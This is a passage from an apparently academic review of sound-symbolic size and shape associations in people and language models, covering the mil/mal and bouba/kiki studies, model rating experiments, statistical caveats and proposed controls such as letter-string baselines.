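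Auracher (2017), in *Sound iconicity of abstract concepts*, used the same kind of test with 30 Japanese students and pictures of big and small animals, such as an elephant and a mouse. The nonce words had the same three consonants and either back vowels ("kotopu") or front vowels ("kipite"). In the first experiment, all the pictures were the same size, so participants had to rely on their knowledge of the animals' sizes. In the second, the small animals appeared in larger pictures than the big ones, and the vowels were still associated with the size of the animal, not the picture. This matters for language models because it shows that the association can involve knowledge about things as well as direct perception.

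Even these tests are not purely implicit. Chen and Huang point out that participants may notice the pairings, because matching and mismatching ones come in separate blocks, and may also learn associations during the experiment. They compared this test with a stricter one, in which people identified a sound while ignoring a shape, or the reverse. Matching and mismatching combinations came in random order. The effect was smaller in the stricter test and took time to build up, so they concluded that the association between vowels and shapes is not completely automatic.

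In a similar experiment on size, *Brain Activity Related to Sound Symbolism*, eleven people compared circles while they heard "bobo" or "pipi". They were slower when the word did not fit the size, but the slowdown was statistically significant only when the sizes differed most. The two words also differ in their consonants, so the result does not isolate the effect of the vowel. Overall, people seem to associate vowels with size without being asked to, but the effect is modest and depends on how much attention the task draws to the match.

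### What could replace reaction time in a model

Timing a model's answers would not help, because producing one token takes about as much computation for a hard question as for an easy one, and the delay a user notices depends largely on how busy the provider's servers are.

One possible substitute is the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens with people's response times on the same forced-choice questions and found that, after adjusting for question length, the two rose and fell together. This may work for puzzles, where both measures reflect difficulty. It suits "mil" and "mal" less well, because Parise and Spence were looking for an effect that appears before people have time to deliberate, and written reasoning is the model's form of deliberation.

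Sapir's question is just as direct when a researcher reads token probabilities instead of the printed word, since the model still has to decide which name suits the larger thing. But token probabilities can also measure interference, as reaction times do. A researcher could tell a model to answer A for "mil" and for small animals, and B for "mal" and for large animals, and then present the word "elephant". In a second conversation, the instructions would pair "mil" with large animals. If the model gave the correct letter a probability of 0.98 under the first instructions and 0.95 under the second, it would print the right answer both times, but the odds of a correct answer would fall from 49:1 to 19:1. If this happened across many carriers, with the letters and the order of the instructions balanced, it would suggest that the reversed pairing made the task harder.

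This would be fairly close to the human test and would share one of its weaknesses, since a model trained on text about Implicit Association Tests may recognise the design. Look-alike words would also remain a problem, because any association between "mal" and "small" would interfere with the sorting just as it would affect a direct answer.

The sorting task that Apsel and Jones used for social stereotypes is less well suited. In a size version, the model would write "mil" or "mal" after each word in a shuffled list that contained "enormous", "tiny" and so on. The score is the share of large words labelled "mal", plus the share of small words labelled "mil", minus 1. If the model labelled six of eight large words "mal" and five of eight small words "mil", the score would be 0.75 + 0.625 − 1 = 0.375. But the model still has to match names with sizes, and it gives all the labels in one reply,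 so it can turn its first few choices into a rule for the rest. Apsel and Jones ran each test 50 times with a new order, which shows how stable the average is but does not make the labels within a reply independent.

A researcher can also avoid mentioning size by having the model continue a sentence, such as "In the corner stood a mal. It was". The researcher then compares how much more likely "huge" is than "tiny" after "mal" with the same ratio after "mil". If the probabilities of "huge" and "tiny" were 0.020 and 0.010 after "mal", and 0.015 and 0.012 after "mil", the ratios would be 2.00 and 1.25. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.6 and corrects for "huge" being generally more common than "tiny" in such sentences. This is probably the least transparent of these tasks, because the model does not have to choose a name or compare two words. The results may depend heavily on the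 sentence, though, so a study would need many sentences as well as many carriers.

Finally, researchers can examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They could record these for sentences about large and small things, find the pattern that separates the two groups, and check whether "mal" lies nearer the large end than "mil" does. This method would not depend on the model answering honestly or unguardedly, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. A pattern can also be present without affecting the model's output, as with the spelling information in embeddings. To show that the pattern affects the model's choice, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it and see whether the choice changed. They would still not know whether the pattern came from the vowel or from a look-alike word.

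None of these methods can guarantee that the answer came from a quick association. Kowalczyk could switch off written reasoning, but models in 2026 can solve fairly hard problems without writing down any steps. Such a model might recognize Sapir's experiment, recall the usual result and produce "mal" as its first token. Its probabilities would look the same as those of a model that had only learned a link between letters and size.

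## What size probes of text models have found

Early size probes of language models had little human data to compare with. Loakman and colleagues used seven pairs of names and ten judges, and Jeong and colleagues calculated the expected answers for their nonce words from ratings of other words. Two studies from 2026 used more human data. Kowalczyk gave three models 40 nonce words that 103 people had already rated for size. Zhao had three other models rate thousands of minimal pairs, then tested the resulting predictions on 1,388 people. Both studies found size associations that differed between models. In Kowalczyk's study, the associations also changed with the rating scale and the spelling.

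### The human ratings

The 40 words come from a questionnaire in Shinohara and Kawahara's *A Cross-linguistic Study of Sound Symbolism* (2016). Speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean were asked to imagine an exotic language with many adjectives for size. A speaker of this language finds a jewel in a box and describes it with one of the adjectives. Participants guessed the jewel's size on a scale from 1 (very small) to 4 (very large).

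Each word repeats one vowel and one consonant, as in "ibib". The researchers combined five vowels (i, e, a, o and u) with four voiced consonants (b, d, g and z) and their voiceless counterparts (p, t, k and s), which gives eight words for each vowel. They counted "i" and "u" as high vowels, "e" and "o" as mid vowels, and "a" as a low vowel.

All four groups rated back vowels as larger than front vowels. The t-statistics, which divide an estimated difference by its uncertainty, ranged from 7.89 to 13.37. With this many ratings, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2 or below −2. Chinese, English and Japanese speakers also rated words with voiced consonants as larger (t = 3.57, 6.57 and 19.97). Korean speakers did not, possibly because they voice consonants like "t" between vowels and may have read "itit" with a sound close to "d".

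Results for vowel height were less consistent across languages. Chinese speakers clearly rated lower vowels as larger (t = 9.48). The effects for English (t = 1.74) and Korean (t = 1.95) speakers were significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. Japanese speakers showed almost no overall trend (t = 0.25) and rated the mid vowels as larger than "a". Humans therefore show no single height pattern that a model could match or reverse, although every group gave "i" the lowest average rating.

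Shinohara and Kawahara left open whether people learn these associations from vocabulary. They mention that Korean has a set of sound-symbolic words in which "a" and "o" can indicate smallness, yet the Korean participants rated those vowels as large, which makes learning from vocabulary less likely.

### Three models and forty words

Kowalczyk gave three models nearly the same instructions. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model trained on images and text. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a very large Chinese model trained on text alone. Qwen3.5-9B is a much smaller Chinese model that also handles images and has 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model rated every word from 1 to 4 and also chose between 1 (small) and 2 (large). Kowalczyk calculated expected ratings from the token probabilities.

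The words appeared in ordinary spelling, in IPA, and in IPA with spaces between the symbols. The following table combines the three spellings and gives the statistically significant differences, with the size of the t-statistic in brackets.

| Model and scale | Front or back vowel | Voicing of consonants | Vowel height |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 1–4 | back larger (4.76) | voiced larger (2.18) | mid larger than high (3.23) |
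| GPT-4o-mini, 1–2 | back larger (5.78) | voiced larger (3.22) | mid larger than high (3.88) and low (3.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 1–4 | none | voiced larger (2.68) | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 1–2 | none | voiced larger (2.22) | low larger than high (2.38) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1–4 | none | none | low smaller than high (4.58) and mid (5.01) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1–2 | none | none | low smaller than high (2.61) and mid (3.92) |

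GPT-4o-mini came closest to the human ratings. It departed from the general trend only in rating mid vowels as larger than "a", which the Japanese participants also did. However, it matched people more in which vowels it rated as larger than in how much larger it rated them. Its average ratings for the five vowels were close together on the four-point scale, while people's were well apart. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek also tended to rate "e" as fairly large, while people rated it closer to "i".

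Qwen showed the opposite pattern for vowel height. Since "a" was the only low vowel, this means Qwen gave its lowest ratings to the words with "a". If the pattern carried over to Sapir's pair, Qwen would choose "mil" as the name of the large table.

DeepSeek is the most relevant model for testing whether text alone is enough, since it never learned from pictures or recordings. Kowalczyk concludes from its results that a model can extract human-like size symbolism from text. The results support this reasonably well for consonants, where the effect appeared on both scales, but only weakly for vowels. DeepSeek rated "a" as larger than the high vowels on only one scale, and the value of 2.38 barely passes the threshold after correction for the three comparisons between height levels.

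The figures in the table probably overstate the certainty of all these results. The analysis counts 120 separate items, but there are only 40 words, each spelled three ways. If a model rated all three spellings identically, the second and third would add no information, and the t-statistics would be too large by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. GPT-4o-mini's 4.76 for back vowels would fall to 2.75 and still be convincing, but its 2.18 for voicing would fall to 1.26. The ratings did vary with spelling, so the true correction is smaller.

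### How scale and spelling changed the results

Kowalczyk also analysed each spelling separately, which avoids counting words three times. The next table gives the significant vowel effects.

| Model and scale | Ordinary spelling | IPA | Spaced IPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 1–4 | back larger (2.11) | back larger (4.21); mid larger than high (3.05) | back larger (3.18); high larger than low (2.78) |
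| GPT-4o-mini, 1–2 | back larger (3.46); mid larger than high (3.60) | back larger (5.21); mid larger than high (3.64) | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, both scales | none | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1–4 | none | none | back larger (3.21); low smaller than high (6.80) and mid (6.69) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1–2 | none | low smaller than high (3.92) and mid (5.25) | none |

The table omits two differences between mid and low vowels for GPT-4o-mini because the thesis's description of their direction contradicts the signs of the statistics.

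In ordinary spelling, only GPT-4o-mini showed a significant vowel effect. In IPA, Qwen's reversal appeared only with spaced symbols on the four-point scale and unspaced symbols on the two-point scale. Even GPT-4o-mini rated "a" as smaller than the high vowels when given spaced IPA and the four-point scale. These results reflect the format of the question as much as the vowels.

The two IPA versions look much like ordinary spelling because these words use letters that change little in IPA, so "ibib" becomes "\ibib\" or "\i b i b\". Adding a pair of backslashes raised GPT-4o-mini's t-statistic for back vowels on the four-point scale from 2.11 to 4.21. Kowalczyk suggests that the IPA formats direct a model's attention to the sounds. The backslashes may do that by marking the word as a transcription, but they can also change how the tokenizer splits it, and the experiment does not separate these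 two effects.

The format with the most significant results also did not necessarily have the strongest associations. On the four-point scale, spaced IPA made the ratings more uniform. The vowels differed less, at least for GPT-4o-mini, but the ratings otherwise varied so little that small differences became significant. The two-point scale instead pushed the vowels further apart and made the ratings of individual words less consistent.

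Some of the weaker results are likely due to chance. Three models, two scales and three spellings give 18 analyses, each with a test of front against back vowels and a test of voicing. Of these 36 tests, about two would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Chance could explain DeepSeek's two voicing effects in single formats (2.18 and 2.08), but Qwen's 6.80 and GPT-4o-mini's 5.21 are far too large for that.

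### Every letter of the alphabet

Zhao studied the whole alphabet. Its 21 consonants, counting "y", form 210 pairs and its five vowels form 10, which makes 220 contrasts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated 4,420 minimal pairs, about 20 for each contrast, such as "brev" and "brov" for "e" and "o". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then rated the words on nine scales: size, weight, shape (round to spiky), brightness, texture, speed, temperature, pleasantness and elevation.

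From the differences between paired ratings, Zhao calculated a version of Cohen's d for each contrast:

d = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose that in five pairs the word with "o" scored 6, 2, 8, 4 and 5 points higher on size than the word with "e". The mean difference is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so d is about 2.2. If the differences were 20, −10, 15, −5 and 5, the mean would still be 5, but the standard deviation would be 12.7 and d only 0.4. Because d reflects how consistently a letter shifts the ratings from one carrier to the next, a large d can come from a shift of only a few points on the 100-point scale.

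Across all contrasts and scales, the absolute value of d averaged 0.59, well above the value of about 0.18 that random ratings would give with 20 pairs per contrast. The chance value is above zero because absolute values cannot cancel out. All but two of the 220 contrasts showed a significant difference on at least one scale. Effects were 1.2 to 1.5 times as large in pairs where the letter occurred twice as in pairs where it occurred once, as one would expect if the letter itself caused them.

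The models associated "i" with small, bright, fast and light things, and "o" with large, dark and heavy things. The scales overlap a great deal, with a correlation of 0.95 between size and weight across the 26 letters, so these are not all separate findings.

### A correlation of −0.97 from five vowels

Zhao compared the difference in height between the vowels in each of 10 pairs with the pair's value of d for size, and reports a correlation of −0.97. Zhao assigns a height of +2 to "i" and "u", 0 to "e", and −2 to "a" and "o", so "i" and "a" differ by 4, while "i" and "u" differ by 0. The correlation means that the higher vowel in a pair scored as smaller, and that the gap in size was almost proportional to the gap in height.

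The number is weaker evidence than it looks because the 10 pairs come from only five vowels. If "a" is much larger than "e", and "e" is somewhat larger than "i", then "a" is more or less bound to be much larger than "i". Four differences roughly determine the other six. The result therefore has about as much evidence behind it as a graph of five points with only three different heights. Zhao makes a similar point about a more detailed analysis of the vowels, which is that almost any set of four features would fit five of them.

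It also depends on how one classifies the letters. Zhao treats "o" as a low vowel, which suits an American pronunciation of "lot", whereas Shinohara and Kawahara treat it as a mid vowel. A correlation so close to −1 is possible only if the models rated "u" as closer in size to "i" than to "a" or "o". But Newman's participants judged the spoken vowel of "put" to be as large as "a", and all four groups of Shinohara and Kawahara's participants rated back vowels, which include "u", as larger than front ones. The difference may come from spelling, since "u" in a short English word usually stands for the vowel of "cup". The models' ratings match Sapir's contrast between "i" and "a" better than the full human scale.

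### The predictions tested on people

Zhao used the models to generate predictions and then tested those predictions on people, which few other studies of this kind have done. Zhao preregistered the tests, publicly recording the predictions and methods beforehand. In each test, people saw or heard two nonce words and answered a question such as "Which feels bigger?"

| Test | People | Pairs of words | Predicted choices |
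|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, selected pairs | 93 | 54 | 85.3% |
| Printed, all contrasts | 688 | 440 | 65.7% |
| Spoken, selected pairs | 155 | 30 | 76.7% |
| Spoken, randomly drawn contrasts | 452 | 40 | 68.4% |

For the first test, Zhao picked pairs on which the models had shown large and consistent effects. One size item paired "brob" with "brib", and 92.5% of readers chose "brob" as the bigger. The second test used two randomly drawn pairs for every contrast, and agreement fell by almost 20 points. The lower figure better reflects how well the models predict people's choices in general, but it still favours the models somewhat, because Zhao asked about each contrast on the scale where the models had separated the two letters most.

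Size was one of the weaker scales in the second test. Readers made the predicted choice in 57.8% of answers about size, compared with 76.4% for shape and 65.7% overall. The size figure does not measure the mil/mal effect, because it covers 17 contrasts and at least seven of them must have been between consonants, as there are only 10 vowel contrasts.

In the second test, each contrast had two unrelated carriers, so Zhao could check whether people's preference for a letter held when the carrier changed. Preferences in the two carriers correlated at 0.83, and changing the carrier typically shifted the result by about 7 percentage points. The letter therefore mattered much more to human readers than the rest of the word, but a 7-point shift can still change how strong an effect looks when researchers test only one pair.

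When a contrast included one of the six rarest letters, such as "x" or "q", readers chose the rarer letter as the spikier in 80.8% of answers. Adjusting for letter frequency changed each scale's results by at most 4.6 points.

In the spoken tests, native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic heard a synthetic American voice and never saw the words in writing. Every group made the predicted choice more often than chance in both tests. In the second test, averages ranged from 64.4% for Arabic speakers to 70.7% for Japanese speakers. Among the non-native English speakers, those with better English did not score higher.

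The 68.4% is for contrasts that Zhao drew at random, but for half of them Zhao kept a printed pair on which at least 75% of readers had already agreed. The predictions also came from those readers or from Zhao, not from the models, so the figure shows that listeners of several languages share many of the English readers' preferences. In a separate comparison, the models chose between the same words, and their preferences had a correlation of 0.885 with the listeners' across all 70 spoken contrasts.

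One spoken item closely matches Sapir's question. Asked whether "smas" or "smis" felt bigger, 80.1% of listeners chose "smas", nearly the same as the 81% for "a" over "i" in Sapir's collection. But this is only one pair, and "smas" resembles "smash", "small" and "mass".

### Open models and unfamiliar letters

The three models Zhao used are commercial products whose developers do not disclose their training data. As a check, Zhao repeated the ratings with two models that anyone can download. The following figures give the share of the 440 printed pairs on which a model preferred the same word as most readers, so guessing would score about 50%.

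| Model | Pairs on which it agreed with most readers |
|---|---|
| The three commercial models combined | 80.8% |
| The three commercial models individually | 72.3–78.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.1% |

Llama matched the majority answer on 65.8% of pairs. The 65.7% from the second printed test is a different measure, the share of individual human answers that matched the prediction. Llama's ratings differed significantly for 144 of the 220 contrasts, compared with 218 for the commercial models. OLMo's ratings were mostly noise, and it did little better than guessing.

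The comparison is slightly unfair to the open models, because Zhao chose the scale for each contrast based on the commercial models' ratings. The open models are probably still weaker on this task.

Finally, Zhao tested whether the way a speaker produces a consonant predicts its associations, using a regression on features such as whether the vocal cords vibrate and whether air flows through the nose. Zhao first removed one pair of consonants at a time, fitted the regression to the rest and predicted the missing pair. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the models' actual effects. This is a lenient test, because when the pair "b" and "t" is missing, the regression is still fitted to 38 other pairs that include one of those letters.

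In a stricter version, Zhao removed all 20 pairs that contained a given letter. The correlation dropped to 0.49, and R² fell from 0.75 to −0.16. A negative R² means that the predictions were further off than predicting the average effect every time. The predicted direction was still right for most letters, but the size was wrong, particularly for "h", "r" and "l", which have no close counterpart among the other consonants. The features therefore describe known letters well but are much less useful for predicting the effect of a new one. Zhao could not run the stricter test on vowels because removing one of the five leaves only six pairs, too few to fit the regression.

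### Round and spiky shapes in image models

Researchers have tested models on shape more often than on size, using nonce words such as "bouba" (round) and "kiki" (spiky). Most of these tests used models that combine text with images, and the results conflict.

In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) report the main positive result. They tested CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images and represents texts and images as points in the same space, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They built 648 nonce words, half from "sharp" letters (such as "kitaki") and half from "round" ones (such as "bodubo"). They identified the direction in CLIP's space that leads from adjectives like "round" and "plump" to adjectives like "spiky" and "jagged", and measured how far each nonce word lay along it.

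In CLIP, a randomly chosen sharp word lies further toward "spiky" than a randomly chosen round word 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated images from the words and measured them in the same way, which gave 74%. People who saw pairs of these images matched them correctly with "kiki" and "bouba" in 73% of answers, but with less famous nonce words from the set they were right only 55% of the time.

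Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, used a method closer to the human experiments. They showed four models 17 pairs of curved and jagged shapes and recorded which made-up syllables each model preferred as a label. BLIP2 and ViLT showed no effect. CLIP and GPT-4o tended to choose the expected syllables, but CLIP's pattern was no longer significant when the analysis used the probabilities of all the syllables instead of only the top choice. When GPT-4o had to make a word from two syllables, it wrote "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 for jagged shapes and 13 for curved ones.

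A year later, *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) tested two versions of CLIP more thoroughly. With real adjectives, the models matched about 80% of the shape pairs correctly, so they could tell the shapes apart and connect them with words. With nonce words, including ones built by Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method, they performed at about chance. They mostly chose the same few labels whatever the picture showed.

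The difference in method may explain much of the conflict. In CLIP, Alper and Averbuch-Elor compared nonce words with adjectives, both of which are text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that this picks up regularities between spelling and meaning in a particular language, but doesn't show that the model connects a nonce word with a shape in an image. They cite Iida and Funakura, who tried to repeat the experiment with Japanese models and did not find the expected effect. In Japanese, "p" occurs in words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby), although people usually associate the sound with sharpness.

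This explanation fits the Stable Diffusion result less well, since that test involved images. But it makes the failures with pictures weak evidence against size associations in text models. To rate "brov" and "brev", a model needs only the kind of link between spelling and meaning that Alper and Averbuch-Elor found in CLIP.

### Newer models

No published size probe appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. Most of the models in Kowalczyk's and Zhao's studies date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may behave differently. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a broader study from October, reports that language models show little of the sensitivity to word parts that shapes how people process nonce words. *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (2026), from November, still describes mixed evidence on whether AI detects correspondences between words and images.

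The closest test of a recent model concerns shape rather than size and uses speech rather than text. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) played recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" to eight models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked whether each word sounded round or pointed. They used the same recordings throughout and varied only the language of the question, asking it in 25 languages and analysing the 10 in which the models most reliably gave a usable answer. Gemini called "bouba" round every time in all 10. It called "kiki" pointed every time in five of them, including Japanese, but never in English, where it called both words round.

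The models also rated 536 other spoken nonce words for roundness and pointedness. Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.39, and those of the best model, Qwen3-Omni, at 0.47. Given how much people agree with one another, the highest correlation one could expect was 0.84.

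## Telling an association from surface statistics

A model that calls "mal" larger than "mil" gives the answer most people give. Five explanations cover most of the possible causes, and more than one may be true of the same model.

### Five explanations for one answer

The narrowest explanation is that a nonce word resembles a real one. "Mal" might seem large because it looks like "mall", in which case the preference is specific to that pair and is not evidence about the vowel.

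If words containing "a" mean large things somewhat more often than words containing "i", a model can learn this letter–meaning regularity from the vocabulary and apply it to any new word.

The model's training data may also describe the experiment. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* names two possible sources of a text model's apparent knowledge of sound: patterns in how letters combine, and written discussion of sound in the training data. From such discussion, a model could learn the mil/mal pair itself, published ratings of other nonce words, or just the general rule that "i" goes with small things.

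Alternatively, the model may have learned how words are pronounced, for example from rhymes and dictionaries, and associated pronunciation with size. That association would still need a source, perhaps the vocabulary again, but it would depend on a word's sound rather than its spelling.

Finally, a model trained on recordings may have learned the link from sound itself, as a person might by hearing large and small things.

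The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Look-alike words | Letter–meaning regularity | Recited literature | Pronunciation | Learned from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New carriers | Preference changes and may reverse | Persists | Persists if the model sees what the question is about | Persists | Persists |
| Unfamiliar letters, with a key to their sounds | Disappears | Disappears | Persists if the key identifies the vowels | Persists | Persists, probably weaker |
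| IPA | Depends on what the symbols resemble | Treats the symbols as ordinary letters | Same or stronger | Follows the sounds the symbols stand for | Persists if the model connects symbols with recordings |
| Audio | Depends on words that sound similar | Persists only if the model turns speech into spelling | Persists if the model recognises the words or vowels | Persists if speech and text share a representation | Strongest, and changes with the acoustics |
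| Published against fresh pairs | No consistent difference | No difference | Stronger for published pairs | No difference | No difference |
| Other languages | Changes with each vocabulary | Follows each language's words and spelling | Follows the published rule everywhere | Follows the local pronunciation | Similar everywhere |

New carriers are the easiest test to run, but they only detect the influence of look-alike words. Separating the effects of spelling and pronunciation requires items that share a vowel letter but differ in vowel sound, such as "zid" and "zide". "Zid" rhymes with "did" and "zide" with "side", and the vowel of "zide" begins close to the "a" of "father". A model that relies on pronunciation should therefore rate "zide" as larger, while one that relies on the letter "i" should rate the two about equally, apart from any effect of the extra "e", which a researcher would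 have to measure separately.

### How a weak regularity produces a unanimous answer

A high percentage in a forced choice may suggest a strong association, but it can come from a very weak one. Suppose that a language has 100 size words with "i" and 100 with "a". Sixty of the "i" words mean small and 40 mean large, while for the "a" words the numbers are the other way round. The odds that an "i" word means small are 60/40, or 1.5, and for an "a" word they are 40/60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is

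(60/40) / (40/60) = 2.25.

Labeling every "i" word small and every "a" word large would be wrong for 80 of the 200 words. But a model that followed this rule would choose "mil" over "mal" as the smaller with every carrier, because 60% is more than 40%, and would score 100%. It would get the same score if the split were 95 to 5, although the odds ratio would then be 361.

Token probabilities can distinguish a weak regularity from a strong one. If one of the two words must be small and the other large, the weak regularity's odds of 2.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.69 that "mil" is the small one. A model whose probabilities accurately reflected the vocabulary would assign 0.69 for the weak regularity and more than 0.99 for the strong one.

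The score also depends on how much the carriers interfere. The regularity shifts the log odds by 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25. Suppose that look-alike words also raise or lower the log odds at random from one carrier to the next, following a normal curve. The model will pick the "i" word as smaller in every pair if there are no such disturbances, in about 84% of pairs if their standard deviation is 0.8, and in about 69% if it is 1.6. A forced choice therefore measures how consistently a preference appears, not how strong it is, in Sapir's participants as well as in models.

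Real vocabularies seem to contain the weak kind of regularity. In *Adversarially Probing Cross-Family Sound Symbolism in 27 Languages*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 30 size adjectives from each language, half meaning small and half meaning large, and transcribed them using recordings by native speakers. They gave simple programs only counts of the sounds in each word. The programs learned from some of the languages and then guessed whether words in another meant small or large.

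When trained on the languages least similar to the test language, decision trees were correct 55.8% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each sound, was correct 52.2% of the time, not reliably better than guessing. The first sound a tree checked for was "a" in 27% of cases and "i" in 24%.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a network to predict size while discarding information about how similar each training language was to the held-out language. It classified 54.4% of the 810 words correctly, about 36 more than guessing would. This is modest evidence that the regularity does not come only from related languages. The word lists began as translations from English, so some borrowed forms may have survived the manual screening and made the languages look more alike than they are. A language model that had learned only this regularity could still choose "mal" in every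 pair.

### Comparing a model with its own training text

The best example of how to separate such explanations is a study of English nouns formed from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness", such as "availability" and "selfishness". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tests whether GPT-J selects the ending by applying rules or by analogy with words it has stored. The study used GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public.

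The researchers generated 50 nonce adjectives for each of four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile, so GPT-J could not have memorised the answers. They then fitted two simple models to the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. One infers rules such as "add -ity after -tive". The other stores every example and chooses the noun ending whose stored examples are most similar overall to the new word. They fitted two versions of each model, one counting every distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence, so that common words weigh more. The table gives the percentage of nonce adjectives for which each version chose the same noun ending as GPT-J, averaged over 12 prompts.

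| Ending | Nonce example | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

Adjectives with the regular endings "-able" and "-ish" can't be used to distinguish rules from analogy, because both predict the same noun. Most studies of rule-like behaviour in language models had used regular patterns of this kind. The predictions can differ only for adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", which take both "-ity" and "-ness". For "pepulative", the rule learner predicts "-ity", the usual ending after "-tive". Counting distinct words that end in "-lative" also favours "-ity", by 88 to 27. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile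 and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so analogy weighted by occurrences favours "-ness", as did GPT-J.

The advantage of analogy in the table is modest. For "-ive", analogy predicts 68.8% of GPT-J's choices, which is not significantly better than the 66.2% for rules based on occurrences and leaves about three in ten unexplained. Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times in the Pile than about those that occur ten times or fewer, even with the most regular endings. They argue that frequency should not have mattered if GPT-J built regular nouns by rule each time. The result shows that GPT-J stores many familiar words, but it is less direct evidence about how the model treats new ones.

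When 22 native speakers judged the same nonce adjectives, an analogy model that counts each distinct word once matched their majority choices best, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 only 44% and 40%. A few very common words seem to influence language models more than they influence people.

This could matter for size, because "big" and "small", two of the most common size words in English, break the expected pattern. A model that gives weight to every occurrence might therefore associate "i" with large size, although "little" and "large" would have the opposite effect. Nobody appears to have calculated the net effect for a model's training text, or checked whether it could explain a reversal like the one in Kowalczyk's results for Qwen.

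The same design would supply the most important missing control, a letter-string baseline. A researcher would take the size words in an open model's training text, fit a simple program to their letters and letter pairs, and have it choose between the same nonce words as the language model. If the program predicted the language model's choices as well as the model's own repeated answers did, a letter–meaning regularity would be enough to explain those choices. Evidence of something more would require the language model to depart systematically from the baseline, for example by treating "zide" as larger than "zid". The most useful pairs, like the "-ive" adjectives, are those for which the explanations predict different choices.

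No published study of size seems to have run this baseline on a language model's own nonce words. Zhao adjusted for how common each letter is, but a letter's overall frequency does not show whether it is especially common in words for small things. A suitable model is also hard to find. OLMo 2 has public training data, but its size ratings in Zhao's study were mostly noise.

### Recited literature

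Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data include the test material. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using language models alongside human word ratings, recommends searching the training data where they are public and replacing any test words found there with new words and new human judgments. With commercial models, researchers can use material that is very unlikely to be in the training data or that appeared after the model's stated cutoff date. The guide warns that outsiders may not be able to verify such dates.

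Sapir's pair fails all of these tests because the literature has repeated it for almost a century. Kowalczyk's 40 words were safer but not new, because the original human study had been in print for years. A model's training data might have included that study's conclusions even if it contained no rating for "ibib".

Zhao's material is much better protected against memorized answers. The nonce words were new, and people judged them in 2026, after the commercial models had produced the ratings Zhao used to make the predictions. The models therefore cannot have been repeating those people's answers. They could still have applied a rule from the literature to the new words. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4's agreement with people rose sharply on some pairs when the prompt named magnitude symbolism, so a model may well have such a rule available.

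One way to detect the rule is to test cases where its simplified textbook version, "high vowels are small and low vowels are large", is wrong. A model that applies this version should call the high back vowel "u" small, whereas people tend to judge it large. Zhao's commercial models placed "u" nearer to "i" than to "a", but English spelling could also explain that. GPT-4o-mini fits the simplified rule less well because it rated back vowels as larger in Kowalczyk's study.

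It is easier to show that a model recognises a famous example, and the clearest case involves shape. When Tsai and colleagues played recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" to Gemini 3.5 Flash and had it choose between a rounded and a pointed shape, it made the expected match every time. Yet its roundness ratings for 536 less familiar nonce words agreed only weakly with people's, and showed almost no sign of depending on the acoustic features that influenced people's ratings. Tsai and colleagues think it plausible that Gemini recognised the two famous words and matched them using what it had learned about them.

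That explanation does not easily account for a version without pictures, in which Gemini called "kiki" round whenever the question was in English. A model repeating the usual result should have called it spiky. Perhaps the pair of shapes made the experiment recognisable. Either way, a perfect score on a famous pair did not carry over to new words, so a study of size should report "mil" and "mal" separately from its new pairs.

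### Taking away the familiar letters

If a model's preference depends on particular letters, changing the letters should remove it. Zhao's held-out-letter analysis instead tested a regression that Zhao had fitted to the models' ratings, and its predictions became much worse for letters missing from the fitted data. The language models had already seen every letter many times, so the result shows how well articulatory features describe the ratings, but not whether a language model could judge a letter it had never seen.

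Letters that share a sound offer some evidence about the effect of spelling. Zhao assigned the same sound, /k/, to "c", "k", "q" and "x", so the articulatory features predict no difference between them. People still distinguished these letters. The commercial models must have distinguished at least four of the six pairs, because only two of all 220 contrasts showed no significant difference on any scale. Pronunciation may explain some of these differences, since "x" usually sounds like "ks" and "c" can sound like "s". But "k" and "q" differ much more on the page than in speech, which suggests that the models have learned some associations with the letters themselves.

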